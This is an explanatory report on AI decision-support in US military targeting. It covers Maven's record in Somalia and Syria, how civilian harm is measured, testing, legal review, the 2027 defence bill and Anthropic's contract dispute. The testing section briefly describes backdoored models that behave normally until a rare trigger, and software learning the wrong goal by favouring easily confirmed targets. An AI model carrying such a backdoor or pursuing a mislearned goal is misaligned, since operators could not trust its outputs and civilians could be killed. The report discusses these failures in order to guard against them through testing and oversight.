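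Deaths near genuine targets also tended to surprise the attacker. Families were sheltering in buildings that looked empty, or someone walked into the area in the last seconds before the strike. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which makes a person approaching from the side harder to see.

Lewis and Ilachinski propose tools to address these failures. One would watch the area around the target and alert the crew when somebody enters it. Another would compare the latest picture with the one used for the collateral damage estimate and point out new cars beside a house. A third would warn the crew that it is now tracking a different lorry from the one it was following. A fourth would spot a red cross on a roof, which Australian forces have already tried in field experiments.

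Mistakes by such tools would usually be less dangerous than mistakes in a target nomination. The crew loses a few seconds if an alert misidentifies a goat as a child, but a farmer wrongly nominated as a fighter may die. Protective alerts still carry some risk of automation bias, and a crew that gets too many false ones will start ignoring them.

RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) argues that large general-purpose models could fill gaps in analysts' thinking that lead to civilian deaths, if they supplement analysts rather than replace them. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies 12 pathways by which operations harm civilians, so that developers can address specific problems.

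This research gives strong evidence about why civilians die but much weaker evidence that AI prevents those deaths. The best results Lewis and Ilachinski report came from changes to orders and tactics. After analysts studied the causes of civilian harm in Afghanistan in 2009, commanders changed the rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and the harm fell by 20% within a year. Lewis and Ilachinski also say they do not see armed forces seeking equipment to protect civilians. A force could therefore buy a lot of AI without getting any of the tools they describe.

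In November 2026 a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked the company's focus on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. Its emphasis was different in March, when its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said AI had made the Iran campaign "substantially more productive", as Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports. A system can be both productive and protective, but the claim that Maven protects civilians comes from its supplier, and only casualty figures could support it.

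### Somalia before and after Maven

The Pentagon introduced Maven's image recognition at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. American forces there were fighting al-Shabaab, an armed group linked to al-Qaeda. Developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country, so the software should have been relatively well suited to the terrain.

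*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses this date to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The casualty figures come from Airwars, a nonprofit that records civilian harm, which worked with The Intercept on the study. According to *Back Again* (2023), Airwars combines news reports, American military statements, research by human rights groups, official replies to information requests and Somali social media for its Somalia records. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's account of the study, except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

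| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but does not claim to prove that Maven caused the extra deaths. Shabibi names other possible causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

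Much of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher number of deaths per strike.

Chance could explain some of the rest. About 9 of the 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful, compared with about 31 of the 153 (slightly more than one in five). With numbers this small, the true change in the share of harmful strikes could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

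A larger problem is that the United States loosened its rules nine months before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that before the change, forces could generally target suspected al-Shabaab members only if those people threatened the United States. Under the new rules, forces could attack anyone they judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes.

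The study's "before" period therefore includes about fifteen months under the strict rules and nine under the loose ones, while its "after" period falls entirely after the rules were loosened. The "after" period would probably show more deaths even if Maven had never reached Somalia. The Pentagon's strike counts fit this explanation. They had already more than doubled in the year the rules changed, from 14 in 2016 to 35 in 2017, and they reached 45 in 2018.

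Civilians were also dying under the new rules before the software came into use. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records two men reported killed in a strike near Bariire on 16 October 2017. According to The Intercept (2019), Amnesty International found that another strike killed three civilian men on 12 November, and blamed the broader mandate for creating the conditions for such incidents.

Maven may still have had an effect despite the rule change. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) reports 28 strikes in early 2019, a much faster pace than in 2018. Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting, so it may have contributed to the increase. If it did, deaths in the extra strikes are partly due to the software, and adjusting for the number of strikes would remove that effect from the analysis. The adjustment is correct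 if commanders would have ordered those strikes anyway.

Loose rules could equally have hidden a benefit from Maven, since deaths per strike might have risen further without it. Comparing April to November 2017 with the same months of 2018 would keep the broad rules constant and account for seasonal differences, but it would include even fewer strikes, so it could reveal only a large effect. The software was also an early version that had poor recognition rates in unfamiliar terrain. The Somalia figures are a good reason to reject any confident claim that AI protected civilians there, but they provide little evidence about whether today's system protects civilians.

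### The van near Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. Most of the surveillance equipment was trained on the compound. Shabibi reports in The Intercept article *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. The article credits Manson's book with revealing Maven's role.

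Barakat Ahmad Barakat was in a van with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. He said they had finished work at an olive press and were driving him home, unaware of the raid. The strikes killed both friends and blew off his right hand. A few days later General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van had "displayed hostile intent".

A Pentagon assessment in June 2020 concluded that men in a van were a threat because they had ignored warning shots. *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the assessment, which NPR sued to obtain. Troops had watched the van drive 165 metres towards American soldiers and had not tried to stop it. An aircraft then fired across the unlit road about 15 metres ahead of the van. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react.

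Other parts of the official account were also weak. A pilot had taken an explosion after the strike as a sign of weapons in the van, but the assessment could not establish what had exploded. It recommended a secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were fighters, but Central Command later found no record that one was written. The military apparently never contacted Barakat. According to Just Security, the military called the claim of civilian casualties "not credible" partly because the photographs supplied by NPR and Airwars lacked metadata showing when and where they were taken.

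After NPR's reporting and pressure from members of Congress, Central Command opened a second review. In 2024, it said the review was "nearing the end" (NPR, *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi raid*, 2024). Shabibi writes that Central Command never released the results.

If Manson's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and people judged it to be hostile. The case is awkward for the humanitarian argument because Lewis and Ilachinski want software to notice people who have strayed into an operation, and here the detection seems to have led to an attack on people who might otherwise have driven past. The same alert could have given the troops more time to warn them. The outcome depends on the orders that accompany the alert, so a test that counted only correct detections would rate Barisha a success.

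### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing strikes with and without AI requires knowing which strikes used it, and the American military may not know. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the military later accepted. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that Maven helped identify the more than 85 targets hit that night. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first saw "no indication" of AI in the targeting, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed al-Rawi was one of those the officer had described.

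A useful record would also show what the software did, such as finding a target, ranking it or warning of a child nearby, because these uses could have opposite effects on civilians. Such records are feasible, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI, and staff could copy that notice into the strike file.

Even with good records, an investigator needs strikes to compare. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. That leaves few strikes without Maven, so an investigator would have to compare different uses of it or look at similar strikes from before it existed.

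The strikes being compared must also have similar targets and follow similar rules. These invented figures show how a change in the targets can reverse the result.

| Place | Without AI: strikes that harmed civilians | With AI: strikes that harmed civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Open country | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Towns | 6 of 20 (30%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| All strikes | 10 of 100 (10%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

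With AI, strikes were less likely to harm civilians in both open country and towns, but the overall rate rose because more of the strikes were in towns, where civilians were more likely to be harmed. Comparing the rates for each setting separately is fair if commanders had to fight in towns for other reasons, but the overall rate matters too if they attacked towns because the software made them confident enough to do so.

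An investigator needs more than one measure of harm. Lewis and Ilachinski divide the number of strikes that harm civilians by the total number of strikes. In January 2011 analysts saw this rate rising for several types of operation in Afghanistan, and it fell again after headquarters changed its methods. But a strike that kills one person counts the same in this rate as a strike that kills seventy. Average deaths per strike reflect that difference, although a few very deadly strikes can dominate the average. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) described two such strikes in Yemen.

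Small reductions in civilian harm are hard to detect. If AI advice cut the share of strikes that harm civilians from 14% to 10%, an investigator would need about 1,000 strikes with the advice and 1,000 without it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. There were far too few strikes in Somalia for this comparison.

The attacking force should not be the only party that counts civilian deaths. US Africa Command long maintained that its air strikes had killed no civilians in Somalia. In April 2019 it admitted that a strike a year earlier had killed civilians, between two and four according to Airwars. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that the command has acknowledged 106 strikes there so far in 2026 but stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025.

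Outside counts have errors too. Africa Command says al-Shabaab has coerced local people into making false claims. The group also bans smartphones in its territory, according to The Nation, so some real deaths probably go unphotographed. Investigators can limit the effect of these errors by applying the same standard of proof to both periods and publishing a minimum and a maximum count. The people who judge each casualty report should not know whether the strike used AI, in case their opinion of the technology affects their judgment. Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff make the military less likely to do this work itself.

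### How faster targeting can kill more people

Total civilian deaths are the number of strikes multiplied by the average civilian deaths per strike. Suppose a force without AI carries out 100 strikes a month and kills an average of 0.5 civilians per strike, or 50 people. With AI, it carries out 300 strikes a month and kills an average of 0.3 civilians per strike, or 90 people. The average strike kills 40% fewer civilians, but the monthly total is 80% higher. At 0.3 deaths per strike, the force could carry out at most 166 strikes a month without exceeding the original total.

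A supplier could accurately advertise the 40% fall while a human rights group accurately reported the 80% rise. An officer choosing how to carry out one necessary strike has reason to care about the fall, but civilians living under the campaign have more reason to care about the rise.

Defenders of faster targeting can reply that civilian deaths should be compared over the whole campaign rather than over a month. If the force needs 300 strikes to win, it would finish in one month and kill 90 civilians with AI, but take three months and kill 150 without it. The faster campaign would also spare people some of the hunger and disease that come with a longer war.

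This reply depends on the force stopping after 300 strikes. If software keeps supplying new targets, as Gospel reportedly did, the force may still be making 300 strikes a month in the third month, and the three-month total would be 270 deaths. The later targets may also be less important, so the force would gain less from each strike while civilians kept dying at the same rate.

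## Testing, authorising and limiting a system

Armed forces can test a system before they field it and have lawyers review it, which can uncover many faults that casualty counts would show only after people had died. They can also limit where staff may use the system. In the United States, the strictest rules of this kind apply to autonomous weapons. Both chambers of Congress had considered extending such rules to AI decision support, and Congress was still working on a defence bill in December 2026.

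### What a test should cover

Testing usually starts with the model alone. Testers give it cases with known answers and count the mistakes. They need many examples of rare cases. To be 95% confident that software mistakes fewer than 1% of clinics for military sites, they would have to show it 299 clinics without an error, because software with a 1% error rate would pass that test about one time in twenty (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). If it makes one error, they need more than 470 clinics. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

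Testers also need to test how well the model and its users perform together. Suppose the first version gets 100 of every 1,000 target nominations wrong. Reviewers catch 70 of the errors, so 30 wrong targets get through. The supplier then halves the errors to 50, but reviewers who now rarely see a mistake become less careful and catch only 15. That lets 35 wrong targets through, five more than before the model improved. These figures are invented, but they fit the research on automation bias. A realistic test would have targeting staff use the system on a night shift, with a long queue, and count the wrong targets they approve.

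Wartime data is often worse than test data, so testers can switch off a sensor, delay a video feed by an hour, or load a target database containing outdated records like the one behind the Minab strike. They should measure how far the system's accuracy falls and check whether it warns its users. Software that loses its radar feed and still displays 90% confidence is more dangerous than software that reports the loss, even if both make the same number of errors.

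An enemy will also try to deceive the system. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes several ways to do this. One is to feed the system false sensor data during an operation, which testers can imitate fairly easily with decoys and fake radio signals. Another is to tamper with a model beforehand, which is harder to detect because the model may behave normally until it meets a particular trigger. If the trigger occurs in one input in a million, a test with 10,000 ordinary inputs has only about a 1% chance of including it. The armed forces therefore also need to control who can change the model and its training data. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced AI models, but this does not show that they have occurred in a military system.

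Software can learn the wrong goal even without enemy interference. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns to favour minor targets because they are easy to confirm. Another system, trained to follow existing doctrine, might do badly against an enemy who fights in an unfamiliar way. An accuracy score would probably not reveal the first fault, since every target on the list could be genuine. Testers would have to compare the list with the commander's aims.

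These results apply only to the version tested. With the 90-day development cycle used in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a force would need about four rounds of testing a year. A computer can rerun the model's test cases overnight, but 300 cases that each take a person half an hour require 150 hours of staff time. A force might repeat the full test with users only after a major change and use a smaller sample for other updates. It would still need the smaller sample because even an improved model can change how carefully people check its output.

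Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. It also argues that an attacker who cannot anticipate how a system will behave lacks information that the law requires. Developers can fairly reply that no exercise fully reproduces a war. A force can address both concerns by running new software in the background while staff make their own decisions without seeing its advice. Testers then compare the software's advice with the staff's decisions. This exposes the software to real conditions without letting it influence a strike, although testers cannot learn from it how users will react to the advice.

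### Legal review of software that only advises

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under Pentagon policy.

Autonomous weapons clearly need this review. SIPRI finds it less clear whether decision support systems do, especially when the software is one component of a larger system. The ICRC argues that software built into a weapon platform counts as a means of warfare, and software that influences how a force uses its weapons as a method. On this view, a program that nominates targets would need a review even if it were not built into a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make such reviews mandatory.

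Lawyers cannot review everything that influences how a force uses its weapons, since that includes maps, spreadsheets and weather forecasts. A review before purchase also has limited value if lawful and safe use of the software depends on staff checking its output. A workable rule could cover only programs that nominate targets, forecast civilian harm or recommend strikes. Reviewers could attach conditions, such as barring a program's use in towns until testers have measured its error rate there. Reviewers need test results to write those conditions, so testing has to come first.

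### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also calls for realistic testing, with more tests after software changes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about human judgement has lacked a clear definition.

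Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons, but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It may therefore require senior officials to approve a missile that chooses among several ships, but it does not require them to approve a program that lists 500 buildings for attack. A fault in the program could kill more people than a fault in the missile. The usual justification is that a person will catch the mistake, but that person needs time and independent evidence to do so.

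Decision support still has to comply with the law of war and with targeting doctrine. Congress added some duties in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which contained nearly two dozen AI provisions according to LawAI, a group that studies law and artificial intelligence. One provision created a committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI, and another required a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before that framework is ready. A framework that assessed models without their users would miss cases where a better model leads to worse targeting.

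### The 2027 defence bill and the September hearing

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, of May 2026, would have the Pentagon extend its policies to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The new rules would cover testing, human involvement, auditing and quick revalidation after changes. Another section would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A third would speed up the deployment of new models, which would make thorough retesting harder unless the testers got more staff.

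The Senate committee finished its own draft in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require systems to allow human supervision and manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository for failures and near misses. Manual control makes most sense for a weapon that is about to strike. For decision support, the records would be more useful, because switching off a targeting program doesn't withdraw a list it has already produced.

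Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's draft defense bill that is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses questioned whether human approval would be enough. They were concerned that AI is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Senate draft is open to this criticism, since an officer with 86 seconds per target could still have "ultimate human responsibility" on paper. A minimum review time, or a limit on approvals per officer, would be harder to satisfy without changing practice.

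The House passed its version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which was still a bill at that point, on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a repository of test facilities, regional test centres and a trial of automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems. These measures would make testing easier but would not by themselves require anyone to test targeting software. For decision support, the most important part of the earlier drafts is the House committee's wording on systems that make recommendations, because a law without such wording could tighten the rules for weapons without covering advice.

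Applying the rules also takes people. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office would then have to examine more systems with far fewer people.

The Pentagon has also cut its civilian-protection staff. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, under which it set up a centre of expertise and placed specialists in its commands. It began dismantling this work in 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The specialists could check in advance who was using a particular building, and they could help investigate when a strike went wrong. Commanders and legal advisers also have a duty to protect civilians, but they have many other duties and may have no time for such checks on the first day of a campaign.

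### How Britain and NATO differ

Britain's policy applies to AI in general, whether or not it is part of a weapon. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) covers advisory software and requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their parts of the organisation. Britain has also ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it by treaty. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, are similarly broad. They call for lawful, reliable and traceable systems, but each ally decides how to apply the principles.

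This approach avoids the gap in the American directive, though broad coverage does not guarantee rigorous tests. During a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, British forces tested Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system. Human Rights Watch reports that its backers said it could cut targeting from hours or days to minutes, and presented it as a way to double the army's lethality. A trial that measured only speed could satisfy these backers without showing whether the system picked the right targets.

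### Anthropic's refusal of "any lawful use"

A supplier can also limit a system through its contract. Anthropic, whose language model Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, had loosened its terms for national security work. It still barred two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of the dispute.

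In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

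The war with Iran had begun two days after the refusal, and American forces reportedly used Maven with Claude to identify priority targets. Anthropic's terms would have allowed this even if the Pentagon had accepted all of them, because the ban on autonomous warfare did not cover strikes that people approved. Directive 3000.09 has much the same gap.

Anthropic challenged parallel designations in two courts, with different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company, calling the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026) and finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her order permanently blocked the government's measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI,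 *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

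The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction, and appeals courts grant few petitions of this kind.

### Whether suppliers should set limits

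The supplier often knows more than the buyer about where its model fails, which is a good reason to let it refuse uses that nobody has tested. The supplier can also act before legislators do. Under Lin's ruling the government remains free to buy elsewhere, so a supplier's refusal need not prevent the government from pursuing a lawful policy.

Opponents of supplier restrictions worry that they give some control of military operations to company directors, whom voters cannot remove as they can a government. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, takes the ruling to mean that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Staff using a platform with models from several suppliers may also struggle to remember which restrictions apply to which model. Anthropic's restrictions are hard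 to enforce because the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

Suppliers have the best case for limiting how their systems are used when the limit is technical. A company that has not tested its model for forecasting civilian deaths should be able to refuse to sell it for that purpose, much as a crane maker specifies a maximum load. Whether the government may use a working model to watch its own citizens is a political question. A law would settle it better than a contract, and would bind every supplier. Until there is such a law, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits that apply.

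The two sides could reduce the operational risk without settling that larger disagreement. A contract could list the forbidden uses before anyone builds the model into a system, require long notice before the supplier withdraws the model, and rule out remote shutdown during an operation. The Pentagon could also keep a second model ready, but staff would have to test it with users too.

### International talks

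The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a 2023 American initiative, covers decision support as well as weapons. Governments that endorse it commit to testing, training, legal review and oversight by senior officials, but it is not legally binding. Human Rights Watch complains that the declaration and later summit statements refer abstractly to "responsibility", which can obscure the duties states already have. The declaration names the right activities, but a buyer would still need to know how many clinics to include in a test and who could stop the purchase if the software failed.

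In June 2026 the UN convened informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, under a General Assembly resolution. Governments and other groups discussed the subject but did not negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch had asked states beforehand to impose a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It had also proposed that they develop common good practices for testing, legal review and audits. The second proposal seems easier to carry out, because states could compare test methods without first agreeing on which systems to ban.

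States also have to choose where to discuss decision support. Adding it to the talks on autonomous weapons would let them build on a decade of work on human control. But SIPRI notes that states in those talks have mostly avoided focusing on particular technologies, including AI, so negotiators could overlook problems such as poor training data. Negotiators would also have to choose between covering only the software closest to weapons and widening the agenda until the discussion became superficial. The weapons talks are already slow, so adding a second difficult subject might delay both.

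A separate process for decision support systems could look at surveillance and human rights, and borrow from the rules on AI in medicine and policing. It would need time and money to agree on its scope, and its rules might contradict those for weapons. A Patriot battery, for example, could fall under the decision support rules in manual mode and the weapons rules in auto-fire mode. Governments could instead discuss military AI as a whole, without singling out decision support. SIPRI considers this approach flexible but likely to produce only general guidance.

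A process separate from the weapons talks looks like the better choice if it adopts the same definitions of human control. The weapons talks were designed to cover only the moment of attack, and most of the problems described here arise before it. A separate process would still need support from Russia and the United States, which held back the weapons talks in November 2026.

### What the main proposals would prevent and cost

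Reformers have proposed measures ranging from better training to a ban. They address different failures, so a government could adopt several of them together.

| Proposal | What it would mainly prevent | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and audit | Misuse of a system with known faults, and repeated errors | Staff time and secure storage | An audit often finds an error after the strike |
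| Mandatory human checks | Wrong targets that a person could recognise from the evidence | Many hours of skilled work | Checks can become a formality under pressure |
| Pause after grave harm | A second disaster from the same fault | Delayed or cancelled strikes | The first disaster has already happened |
| Prohibition of some uses | All harm from the banned use, if forces obey | Loss of any benefit from that use | Outsiders can rarely verify compliance |

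Training and audit are the least disruptive measures. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose training commanders and technical staff as well as operators, and keeping readable logs of how a system reached its output. Those logs need careful interpretation, because a language model's written reasons may not be its real ones. Near-miss reports would be especially useful, since a reviewer who catches a wrongly nominated target has found a fault without anyone dying. Officers will report near misses only if they do not expect to be punished for them.

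Human checks would prevent more errors but take much more staff time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle, and one named person to be accountable for each engagement. If four stages each required a half-hour review, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or a ten-hour day for 200 people. Commanders who could not spare the staff might have to attack fewer targets. People who worry about the scale of AI-assisted campaigns would welcome this, but commanders facing an enemy offensive would consider it a serious drawback.

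*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes a pause modelled on the practice of some software companies, which stop releasing new features when a service fails too often. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the system would be suspended in comparable missions. An independent team would review the data and the approval process, and the government would publish an account of the system's role. The ICRC similarly recommends that forces retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their safety or legality.

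The length of the pause would depend on how widely the force applied it. After Minab, commanders could have suspended planned strikes on fixed sites while continuing to intercept missiles. If 2,000 such sites remained on the list and each took half an hour to recheck, 50 analysts working ten-hour days would finish in two days. Commanders would resist even this delay in the first week of a war, when surprise matters most. An enemy could also fabricate evidence of civilian deaths to trigger a pause. A short automatic suspension, which an independent reviewer could extend or end, would limit that risk.

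A ban would prevent the most harm where testing cannot make a use safe, but a broad ban could also remove protective tools. Human Rights Watch's moratorium would cover any AI system that serves as the basis for a targeting decision. On a broad reading, this might include software that compares old and new pictures and warns that a barracks has become a school. A narrower ban could stop forces from nominating people as targets because of their phone records and contacts. This would prevent the false positives that fill target lists made this way, but forces would miss some fighters whom analysts would not otherwise have found.

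The Senate draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would not stop AI from helping to choose the weapon's target. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill that would ban that as well. Either ban would be difficult to enforce from outside, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program suggested its target. Inspectors would need records of how staff chose each target, so a government that intends to enforce a ban must first require staff to keep them.
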